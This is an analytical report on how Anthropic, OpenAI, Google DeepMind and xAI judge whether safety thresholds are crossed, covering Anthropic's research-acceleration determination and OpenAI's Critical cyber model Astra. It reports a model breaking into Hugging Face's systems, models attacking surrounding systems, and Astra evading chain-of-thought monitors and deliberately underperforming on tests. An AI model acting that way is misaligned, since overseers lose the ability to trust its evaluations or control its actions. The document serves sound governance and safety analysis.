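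The estimate also depends on which past period is used for comparison. METR compared recent progress with an average over nineteen months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. If progress during Anthropic's fastest such period had been 10 percent faster than METR's average, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7.

I think Cotra's reading fits the purpose of the threshold better. A threshold meant to give early warning of runaway acceleration shouldn't depend on working out what would have happened without AI. But the strict reading isn't absurd, and Anthropic could have adopted it without breaking any rule in its policy.

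### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in its prospectus, a document describing the business and its risks that US law required because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The first version was part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Zinner compared that version's account of the research threshold with those in the two amendments that followed.

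In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had happened. It also said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

On 2 November, Anthropic added to the warning an admission that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes another new passage, in which Anthropic said that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition.

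On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, and kept the admission about past acceleration. It also explained that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators".

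Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, on 9 November. The company did not believe Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and thought the model was not close to being able to replace its research staff. Unlike the card, which covered only Mythos 5.2, the determination was about a trend across models, including some that Anthropic had not yet released and perhaps had not yet trained.

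The two documents differ without contradicting each other because the threshold in version 3.4 depends on what Anthropic expects. If it had required Anthropic to *observe* a doubling, the company could have given the same account of its current models and not declared the threshold met. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, so an outsider can't tell whether the company was being cautious or had very little doubt.

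METR published its findings during the two weeks between a prospectus with no designation and one with a determination. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had already written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the publication may not have prompted the determination. But METR had by then spent eleven weeks asking Anthropic's staff about the threshold, and its investigation may have influenced them earlier.

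The share sale may have mattered as well. A company can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason for disclosure that it didn't have when it wrote its Risk Report in August. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would assess itself more honestly once a crossing no longer implied a pause. The determination fits that prediction, but it would be better evidence if Anthropic had made it without a share sale pending.

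### What the determination required

Meeting the threshold triggered the plans described in the previous section, but did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The plans include keeping records of all important development work, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company would use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

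The record-keeping addresses a danger that Anthropic describes in the prospectus. As Claude does more to build its successors, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", until no group of people can understand or control them. This danger is also a reason to act on an expectation, because a company that can no longer follow its own research would have trouble setting up the records.

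Before the determination, Anthropic had completed one part of these plans, which was to develop better attacks on its own safeguards. On 10 November, it said it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and promised further reports. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated that page on 2 December, but the July version of the policy was still in force, so the determination had not yet led to new rules.

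It is less clear whether the determination affected Anthropic's two duties to delay. Both concern a model that has crossed the research threshold, and Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 had not. But one also applies if Anthropic will soon have such a model, which is roughly what it now expected. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close.

The policy also had a gap, because Anthropic wrote most of its safeguards for individual models, while the threshold it had met was about the speed of research. In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic acknowledged that rules against deploying dangerous models might need an additional element to deal with the pace of development. It planned a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic declared the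 threshold met about two months before that framework was due.

### The criticism and Anthropic's position

On 18 November, prominent critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, signed a joint statement accusing Anthropic of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop the work immediately and push for a law that would also bind its competitors.

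The institute also says that Anthropic removed "key tripwires" for self-improvement in 2026. This is partly right. Anthropic did drop its earlier threshold about entry-level researchers and its promise to pause. But it kept the threshold for accelerated progress, and had declared it met by the time the institute published its criticism. The institute quoted the "may imminently meet" wording of 2 November but didn't mention the determination eight days later. Anthropic disclosed that determination in an amendment to a prospectus, where it was easier to miss than an announcement on the policy page would have been.

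Tegmark's charge about investors has some support in the first version of the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Whatever they believe about the danger, Anthropic's leaders were deciding whether the company had met a warning threshold for self-improvement while also promoting it to investors.

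Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was by then its responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In September, Amodei had warned that self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

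In his essay of 30 November, Amodei argues that the probability of disaster depends on how developers build their models, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold one back when something looks wrong. He describes the steps Anthropic has taken as voluntary. The pause on general releases that he announced that day was therefore a choice made after Anthropic met the threshold, and the policy did not require it.

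Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but disagrees that a pause in development is infeasible and undesirable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down at home wouldn't be enough. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing that lead.

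Lifland and Amodei agree that AI is speeding up AI research. A more exact threshold would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how a company or a country should respond to that speedup.

### Would a fixed number have worked better?

A rule that compares recent progress with past progress tends to react late. Suppose a company's pace doubles on 1 January, and its rule measures progress over the previous twelve months. At the end of March, the measured acceleration is only 1.25, because nine of the twelve months were at the old pace. It is 1.5 at the end of June and reaches 2 only on 31 December, by which time the company has made two years of progress at the old pace. A shorter window would react sooner, but it would contain fewer models, and one unusually good model could trigger the rule.

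Whether a numerical rule would have done better than Anthropic's judgement depends on which rule the company had written down. The table applies six possible rules to the figures that Anthropic and METR had by 10 November.

| Rule fixed in advance | Evidence | Met by 10 November? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.97 for July, 1.9 in METR's main analysis | No |
| The bottom of the 95 percent interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | No |
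| A factor of 2 cannot be ruled out | Anthropic privately called it plausible in August | Yes, in August |
| The best estimate is at least 1.5, to leave a buffer | 1.97 for July | Yes, in August |
| Researchers are at least twice as productive | More than 2, on Kwa's assumptions | Yes, by early July |
| A model can replace the whole research staff | Mythos 5.2 was not close | No |

The most obvious rule, a best estimate of at least 2, would not have been triggered at all. Anthropic's judgement was faster than that rule, which counts in favour of discretion. But a rule with a safety buffer, or one that required action unless Anthropic could rule out a doubling, would have been triggered about three months before the determination. Anthropic had already used both approaches, the buffer in its first policy and the default to action in its second.

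The buffer rule would also have been fairly easy for outsiders to check. Writing on 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader with only public documents could therefore have seen in late September that the company had passed the rule's limit. A later system card gave a speed-up of about 1.7, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 once it included recent internal models.

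A rule based on such an increase would have to specify in advance the index, the baseline period and which models count, including whether unreleased ones do. If the rule left these choices open, someone who had already seen the data could have defended any figure from 1.1 to 2.9. Even a well-drafted rule might not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so an index that worked in 2026 could be uninformative a year later.

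Letting a company act on its expectations avoids some of these problems, but forecasts can also come late. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If Anthropic's leaders had shared those expectations, a rule based on what they expected would not have led them to act any sooner. A company could guard against both errors with a rule that applies when either a measured figure passes a buffer or its leaders expect a doubling. Its leaders could then declare the threshold met before the figure passed the buffer, but could not delay the declaration after it had.

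In 2026, such a rule would have moved the declaration from November to August. Under version 3.4, though, the main effect would have been an earlier start on security research, record-keeping and reports. The three months would have mattered much more if crossing the threshold had also required Anthropic to slow down.

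## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI decide whether a threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it declared its AI research threshold met. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the framework's highest level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached this level, and it released the model two days later.

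Whether this followed the framework depends on what OpenAI meant by "specified", and on when it decided that Astra had reached the level.

### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework dates from 15 April 2025 and covers three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

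Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many heavily defended systems without human help, or could devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

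Before releasing a High model, OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also needs strong security while developing the model. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework's appendix describes possible safeguards for High models over several pages but doesn't do the same for Critical ones. OpenAI instead promised to "halt further development" until it had worked out what a Critical standard would require, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

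There are two ways to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The first is to build an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The second is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and to keep this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, which the company can declare met on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's fivefold speedup must already have lasted. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to be sure would have built about three new generations by then. OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator and includes the first test to give an earlier warning, but it is much harder to define a superhuman research scientist than to set a number of weeks.

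### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

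The determination reflects both the score and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, gives the same reason Karnofsky gave for biology quizzes: some tests can show that a threshold hasn't been crossed but can't confirm that it has. Reaching the fixed score therefore alerts people, who then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

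The Safety Advisory Group only recommends. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The same leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, for one-year terms in the case of members, and can decide without the group if it wants to. The framework spells out that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of OpenAI's board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. (OpenAI also disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes.)

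On paper, this gives OpenAI's chief executive slightly more freedom than Anthropic's, who must agree on the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has a committee instead, which is a weaker check because the chief executive can appoint and bypass it.

### When a rival takes fewer precautions

OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its required safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

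This is stricter than the clause in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which could apply when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. The public acknowledgement matters most, because outsiders learn from it that the standard has changed. The condition about overall risk matters much less. Once a careless competitor has released a dangerous model to everyone, a second such model adds little risk, so OpenAI could nearly always meet the condition in the situation it wrote the clause for.

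A less conspicuous passage allows OpenAI to consider competitors' behaviour without meeting any of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. The group could decide that weaker safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available. The requirement would be unchanged, so OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce.

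OpenAI did not cite the escape clause in its announcements about Astra. No competitor was publicly known to have done anything that would justify using the clause, and OpenAI described Astra's safeguards as stronger than those of its earlier models.

### Astra, from August to September 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate in hacking competitions rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November 2025. The company began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. In February 2026, six months before Astra, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

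On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

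By then OpenAI was also dealing with an accident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

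On 18 August, OpenAI cited both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It disclosed that, for two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant share of its work with Astra were still on hold. It also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

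OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it also found ways through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

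The threshold requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Flaws in one browser and one operating system are strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but someone determined to release the model without extra precautions could have argued that two systems are not "many". In this part of the decision, OpenAI used its discretion, as Anthropic did in its November declaration, to acknowledge a danger it could have denied by reading the text narrowly.

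### Which steps did the framework require?

In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI presents the slowdown as something its framework required. The framework did require extra safeguards during the development of any model that had reached Critical or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, but OpenAI chose many of the particular steps and the timing of all of them.

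| What OpenAI did | What the April 2025 text required |
|---|---|
| Paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | Only a review of whether its safeguards were still sufficient |
| Treated Astra cautiously from 7 August, when it could not rule out Critical | Extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical, but no rule for an unclear result |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls and continued the rest | Safeguards during development, with no list of what they should be |
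| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | A halt, but only for a model that had reached Critical |
| Declared Critical on 1 September | A judgement on all the evidence, with no deadline |
| Released Astra on 3 September | Permission to release once the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |
| Released it under the old framework | An update was expected first, but OpenAI had not promised one |

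OpenAI's response to uncertainty on 7 August mostly followed habit. Unlike version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no written default for unclear results. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI has treated models with unclear results as over the threshold "out of an abundance of caution", but does not commit the company to doing so again.

The promise to halt is harder to assess. If OpenAI had declared Astra Critical on 7 August, the framework, read literally, would have required it to stop all development of the model until it had specified a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it drew up the new requirements, and declared the threshold met only after they were in place. OpenAI could then say that it had already met the condition for lifting the halt by the time the promise applied.

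This order has an innocent explanation. OpenAI spent the weeks in between collecting better evidence, and its August tests were more convincing than the ones it had on the 6th. A complete halt might also have interrupted safety work, which OpenAI moved into the new secure environments first. Still, a company that decides when to announce that a threshold has been met also controls how long the consequences last, and nothing in the framework would have stopped OpenAI from delaying the announcement until its safeguards were ready.

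OpenAI has even more discretion over when the halt ends, because the halt lasts only until the company has *specified* a Critical standard, and the company writes the specification itself. The halt would end whether OpenAI spent six months on an honest specification or wrote a careless one in an afternoon. OpenAI would still have to find that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk during development, but that is also its own judgement. In August, it described its new requirements in general terms but did not publish them as a Critical standard that an outsider could compare with the safeguards in use.

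The accident at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. OpenAI ties most of its duties to releasing a model or determining that it is Critical, and it had done neither with the model that broke out. The behaviour also fell largely outside the thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI had put "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards" on a list of research topics, because it considered the first not yet ready for a threshold and treated the second as a danger to its other safeguards. It did promise to consider any such tendency when assessing the safeguards on High and Critical models. But OpenAI would not have learned from any test score or declaration that a model was about to leave its test environment. It had measured its models' ability to attack computers more carefully than their tendency to attack ones they had been told to leave alone.

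### How did OpenAI judge the safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A criminal or hostile government could use the model for attacks, or the model could attack something without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI addressed the first danger by training Astra to refuse harmful requests, adding programs that detect and block misuse, applying stricter limits to suspicious accounts, and restricting the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick the model, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI addressed the second danger with better training and with monitoring that can stop the model while it works. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems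 instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol did so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but it is hard to tell from them how much risk remained. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time. The true risk is lower because real attempts aren't independent and the other safeguards would catch many of those that got through, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how well the whole set of safeguards works. Similarly, if the perfect result on the second test had come from 100 tests, a model that misbehaved almost 3 percent of the time could still have passed all of them by luck. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the "absence of observed failures does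 not establish reliability across settings".

The framework calls for OpenAI to set an efficacy threshold, in effect a pass mark, for each safeguard. The 1 September announcement reports Astra's results without these thresholds, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 percent was far above what OpenAI had demanded or slightly below what it had hoped for. OpenAI has also never put a figure on how small the risk must be for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" it. ailabwatch made this objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when the 2025 version came out. It thought the new version clearly better than the old one, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI said so little about how confident it had to be in its safeguards.

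The most difficult judgement concerned monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was better behaved than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed.

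Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, but OpenAI noted that it was less likely to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI considered the model's own good behaviour the main protection and monitoring a second layer. It also noted that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade the monitors. This is a reasonable argument for releasing the model. A sceptic could reply that the evidence of good behaviour comes partly from monitoring, so it is less reliable for a model that is harder to monitor. The framework doesn't specify how much behaviour must improve to make up for a given loss of monitoring, and such a rule would be difficult to write.

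A model that can hide its abilities also makes the next capability assessment less reliable. This did not affect the cyber threshold, since OpenAI declared that Astra had reached it. But OpenAI will sometimes want to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, and a low score is weaker evidence for that if the model could have scored low on purpose. For such cases, the 2025 framework calls for either tests that defeat the deception or a cautious estimate of the model's true abilities.

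### The framework OpenAI has yet to replace

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's own post that day promised only to "evolve" it to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any large training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

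On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the safeguards it uses during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to its April 2025 framework by early December. It has therefore released a Critical model, and continued to develop others, under a framework that it wrote before it had any and that it considers out of date.

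In the meantime, OpenAI has adopted at least one rule that is much more exact than anything in the framework. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. If the monitors find that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, they page the company's safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

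This is a small pre-specified trigger. It has a time limit and a named group of people, and the default is to stop when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity, so a model could still act for about an hour before anyone had to intervene. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. But because the default is set in advance, staff on call at night don't have to decide whether being cautious would hurt their company too much.

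Kaplow's reasoning about rules suggests why OpenAI could fix this trigger but not the one for a Critical model. Alarms come up often, so a rule is worth the effort of writing, and wrongly pausing a training run for a few hours costs little. A decision about a Critical model comes up perhaps once a year and may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Its rarity and cost are good reasons to think harder about it, and also to worry more about the judgement of the people who make it.

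### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Below each one it sets an alert threshold, a test result that gives the company warning before a model reaches the level. Anthropic's first policy used a similar buffer. This approach avoids a problem with OpenAI's indicative thresholds, which a model may meet only after it has crossed the capability threshold.

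Suppose a model that can complete 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks has probably reached a critical level, and the company sets its alert at 60 percent. A model that scores 65 percent sets off the alert. If the company releases a model every two months and each scores five points higher than the last, it has about six months to prepare safeguards before one reaches 80 percent. If it had set the alert at 80 percent, it would have had to build the safeguards while holding back a finished model.

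The alert only helps if the company has to act on it, and Google DeepMind leaves itself a good deal of freedom here. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework relies more than Meta's on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They gave Google DeepMind 12 percent for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, compared with a median of 20 percent for the twelve companies. It did better on the range of dangers it considers, and was the only company to cover all four that they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

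The wording of the levels also affects how useful an early warning can be. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example. METR's work at Anthropic showed that a doubling is hard to measure, but a company can at least set an alert at 1.5 times the earlier pace. It is much less clear where to set an alert for the "substantial acceleration" in the later wording.

### Do xAI's numbers measure the risk?

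xAI has gone furthest in replacing descriptions with numbers, by stating limits as scores on public benchmarks. Anyone with access to the model and the benchmark can run the test and see whether xAI has kept to its limit. No outsider can do this with "meaningful" assistance or "holistic judgment".

A benchmark score only approximates how dangerous a model is, however, and it can be too high or too low. For example, a test might have 100 questions about dangerous biology and a limit of 50 correct answers. One model can solve 40 of the questions and was trained on the answers to another 30. It scores 70 and exceeds the limit, even though it would be less help with a new problem than its score suggests. Another model can solve 80, but its developer has trained it to refuse half of those. It scores 40 and stays within the limit, although a user who got around the refusals would have the more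 dangerous of the two models.

OpenAI has run into both problems. It did not trust Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark, since the model might have seen the answers, so it built a private test. Its 2025 framework also drops what OpenAI calls the "flawed approach" of testing a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards switched on. A single limit on a benchmark score can't distinguish a model that can't help from one that refuses to. OpenAI now measures ability on a version that almost never refuses, and then tests the safeguards separately.

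Even when a score is accurate, harmless models eventually exceed a fixed limit, as Anthropic found in its biology tests. A company then has to stop releasing models or raise the limit.

xAI's record illustrates this. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. A draft is not a promise, and xAI may have had good reasons to think the thresholds were badly chosen. But outsiders could see that the model had exceeded them, and could see that they had then disappeared, only because xAI had written them as numbers.

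The study's scores for xAI suggest that the larger weakness is in treating risks, which includes safeguards and what happens when a limit is exceeded. xAI received 5 percent for this, the lowest score of the twelve companies. For analysing and evaluating risks it received 21 percent, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it was one of only two companies to stand out for describing how a catastrophe might unfold. By 2026 its framework had exact limits again, but the Future of Life Institute found the same gap in risk treatment, which even perfect measurement would not have closed.

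### Can outsiders predict what a company will do?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, tried to measure what the frameworks commit companies to. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, both on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

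Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere was last with 8. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, while no AI company has yet had to manage a catastrophe. What AI companies have already written is a more useful comparison, and a framework that copied the best provision for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

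The rankings deserve some caution because the researchers scored only the text of each framework. A careless company that writes well could outscore a careful one that writes little. The researchers also gave credit for promising a process without judging whether the process was any good. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the framework, gave Meta only 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

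Their main finding is that commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. This result is partly built into the method, which automatically scores a phrase like "we may consider" lower than "we will". But the Astra case allows a rough independent test. Someone who had read OpenAI's framework on 6 August 2026 and learned that a Critical model was coming could have predicted that OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards and that its leadership would make the final decision. They would probably also have predicted a halt to the model's development and a new version of the framework before the model's release. They could not have predicted that OpenAI would treat an unclear result as a warning, continue part of the work, and release the model within four weeks.

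Some of the surprising decisions were cautious. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in and held back its largest run, though the framework required neither. Unpredictable decisions can be good, but they are harder for governments and competitors to plan around, and they give the public little basis for judging how far to trust the next one.

The top two companies' scores are already out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause. A new assessment would probably give Anthropic fewer points for what it will do about a dangerous model and more for what it will disclose. OpenAI has since added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a much lower bar for serious harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework still has the wording that the study scored, including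 the promise to halt, but OpenAI has since shown how much discretion that wording leaves the company.

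## Who can check a company's judgement?

Under a fixed trigger, an outsider can check a company's decision by comparing the test result with the rule. Under a discretionary trigger, such as the one OpenAI applied to Astra, no test result settles the question, so an outsider has to see the evidence the company's leaders had and judge whether their reasons were good. Even then, the outsider can usually conclude only that the decision was reasonable or unreasonable, not that it was right or wrong. When METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, its different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that always picked the convenient end of such a range might never make a decision that looked clearly wrong, and its bias would show only over many decisions. If close calls were equally likely to go either way, ten in a row would favour the company about once in a thousand times,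 but a company that makes three close calls a year would need more than three years to make ten.

The people who decide are likely to be somewhat biased, since a delay hurts them too. A check on them is more or less useful depending on what the checker can see and stop, and who appoints the checker.

### Checks inside the company

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has the most access to the relevant information. The officer is one of the two people who decide on a release, and could in principle refuse to approve it. But Anthropic has filled the post from its own leadership, with Kaplan and McCandlish. They understand the models better than almost any outsider could, but they have about as much to lose from a delay as the chief executive does.

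A company's board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so it can stop almost anything, but it gets most of its information from the executives it supervises. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision about safeguards only if it knows about the decision. At Anthropic, the executives choose which argument to make for going ahead. They need the board's approval if that argument relies heavily on marginal risk, but not if they argue that the model is below a threshold.

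The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the business. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who elect their own successors. In version 3.2 of its policy, from 29 April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. It also formally required regular briefings for the trustees. The power to approve reviewers is useful because a company could otherwise pick friendly ones. But the Trust can't hold back a model while it waits for a review, and according to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one as of the August Risk Report.

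Employees can see a good deal too. Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy forbids retaliation against those who report them. In early 2026, the company added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These channels work best when the scaling policy contains definite rules. An engineer who notices that a test finished three days late can report it, and somebody can look up the deadline. But if the engineer thinks the chief executive gave too little weight to a worrying transcript, there is no breach to report, because the policy leaves that judgement to the chief executive. As Anthropic loosened its rules, it also reduced the number of things its staff could report.

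### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

All of these people work for the company or got their powers from it, unlike outside evaluators. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report is the most detailed public example of outsiders checking a discretionary judgement.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't dangerously automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

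METR objected most strongly to the survey's answer options. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. If all sixteen employees had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have had to answer "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people write in any figure.

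The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the title, told staff at the start that their answers would be a main input on ruling that level in or out, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Even so, five of the sixteen at first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

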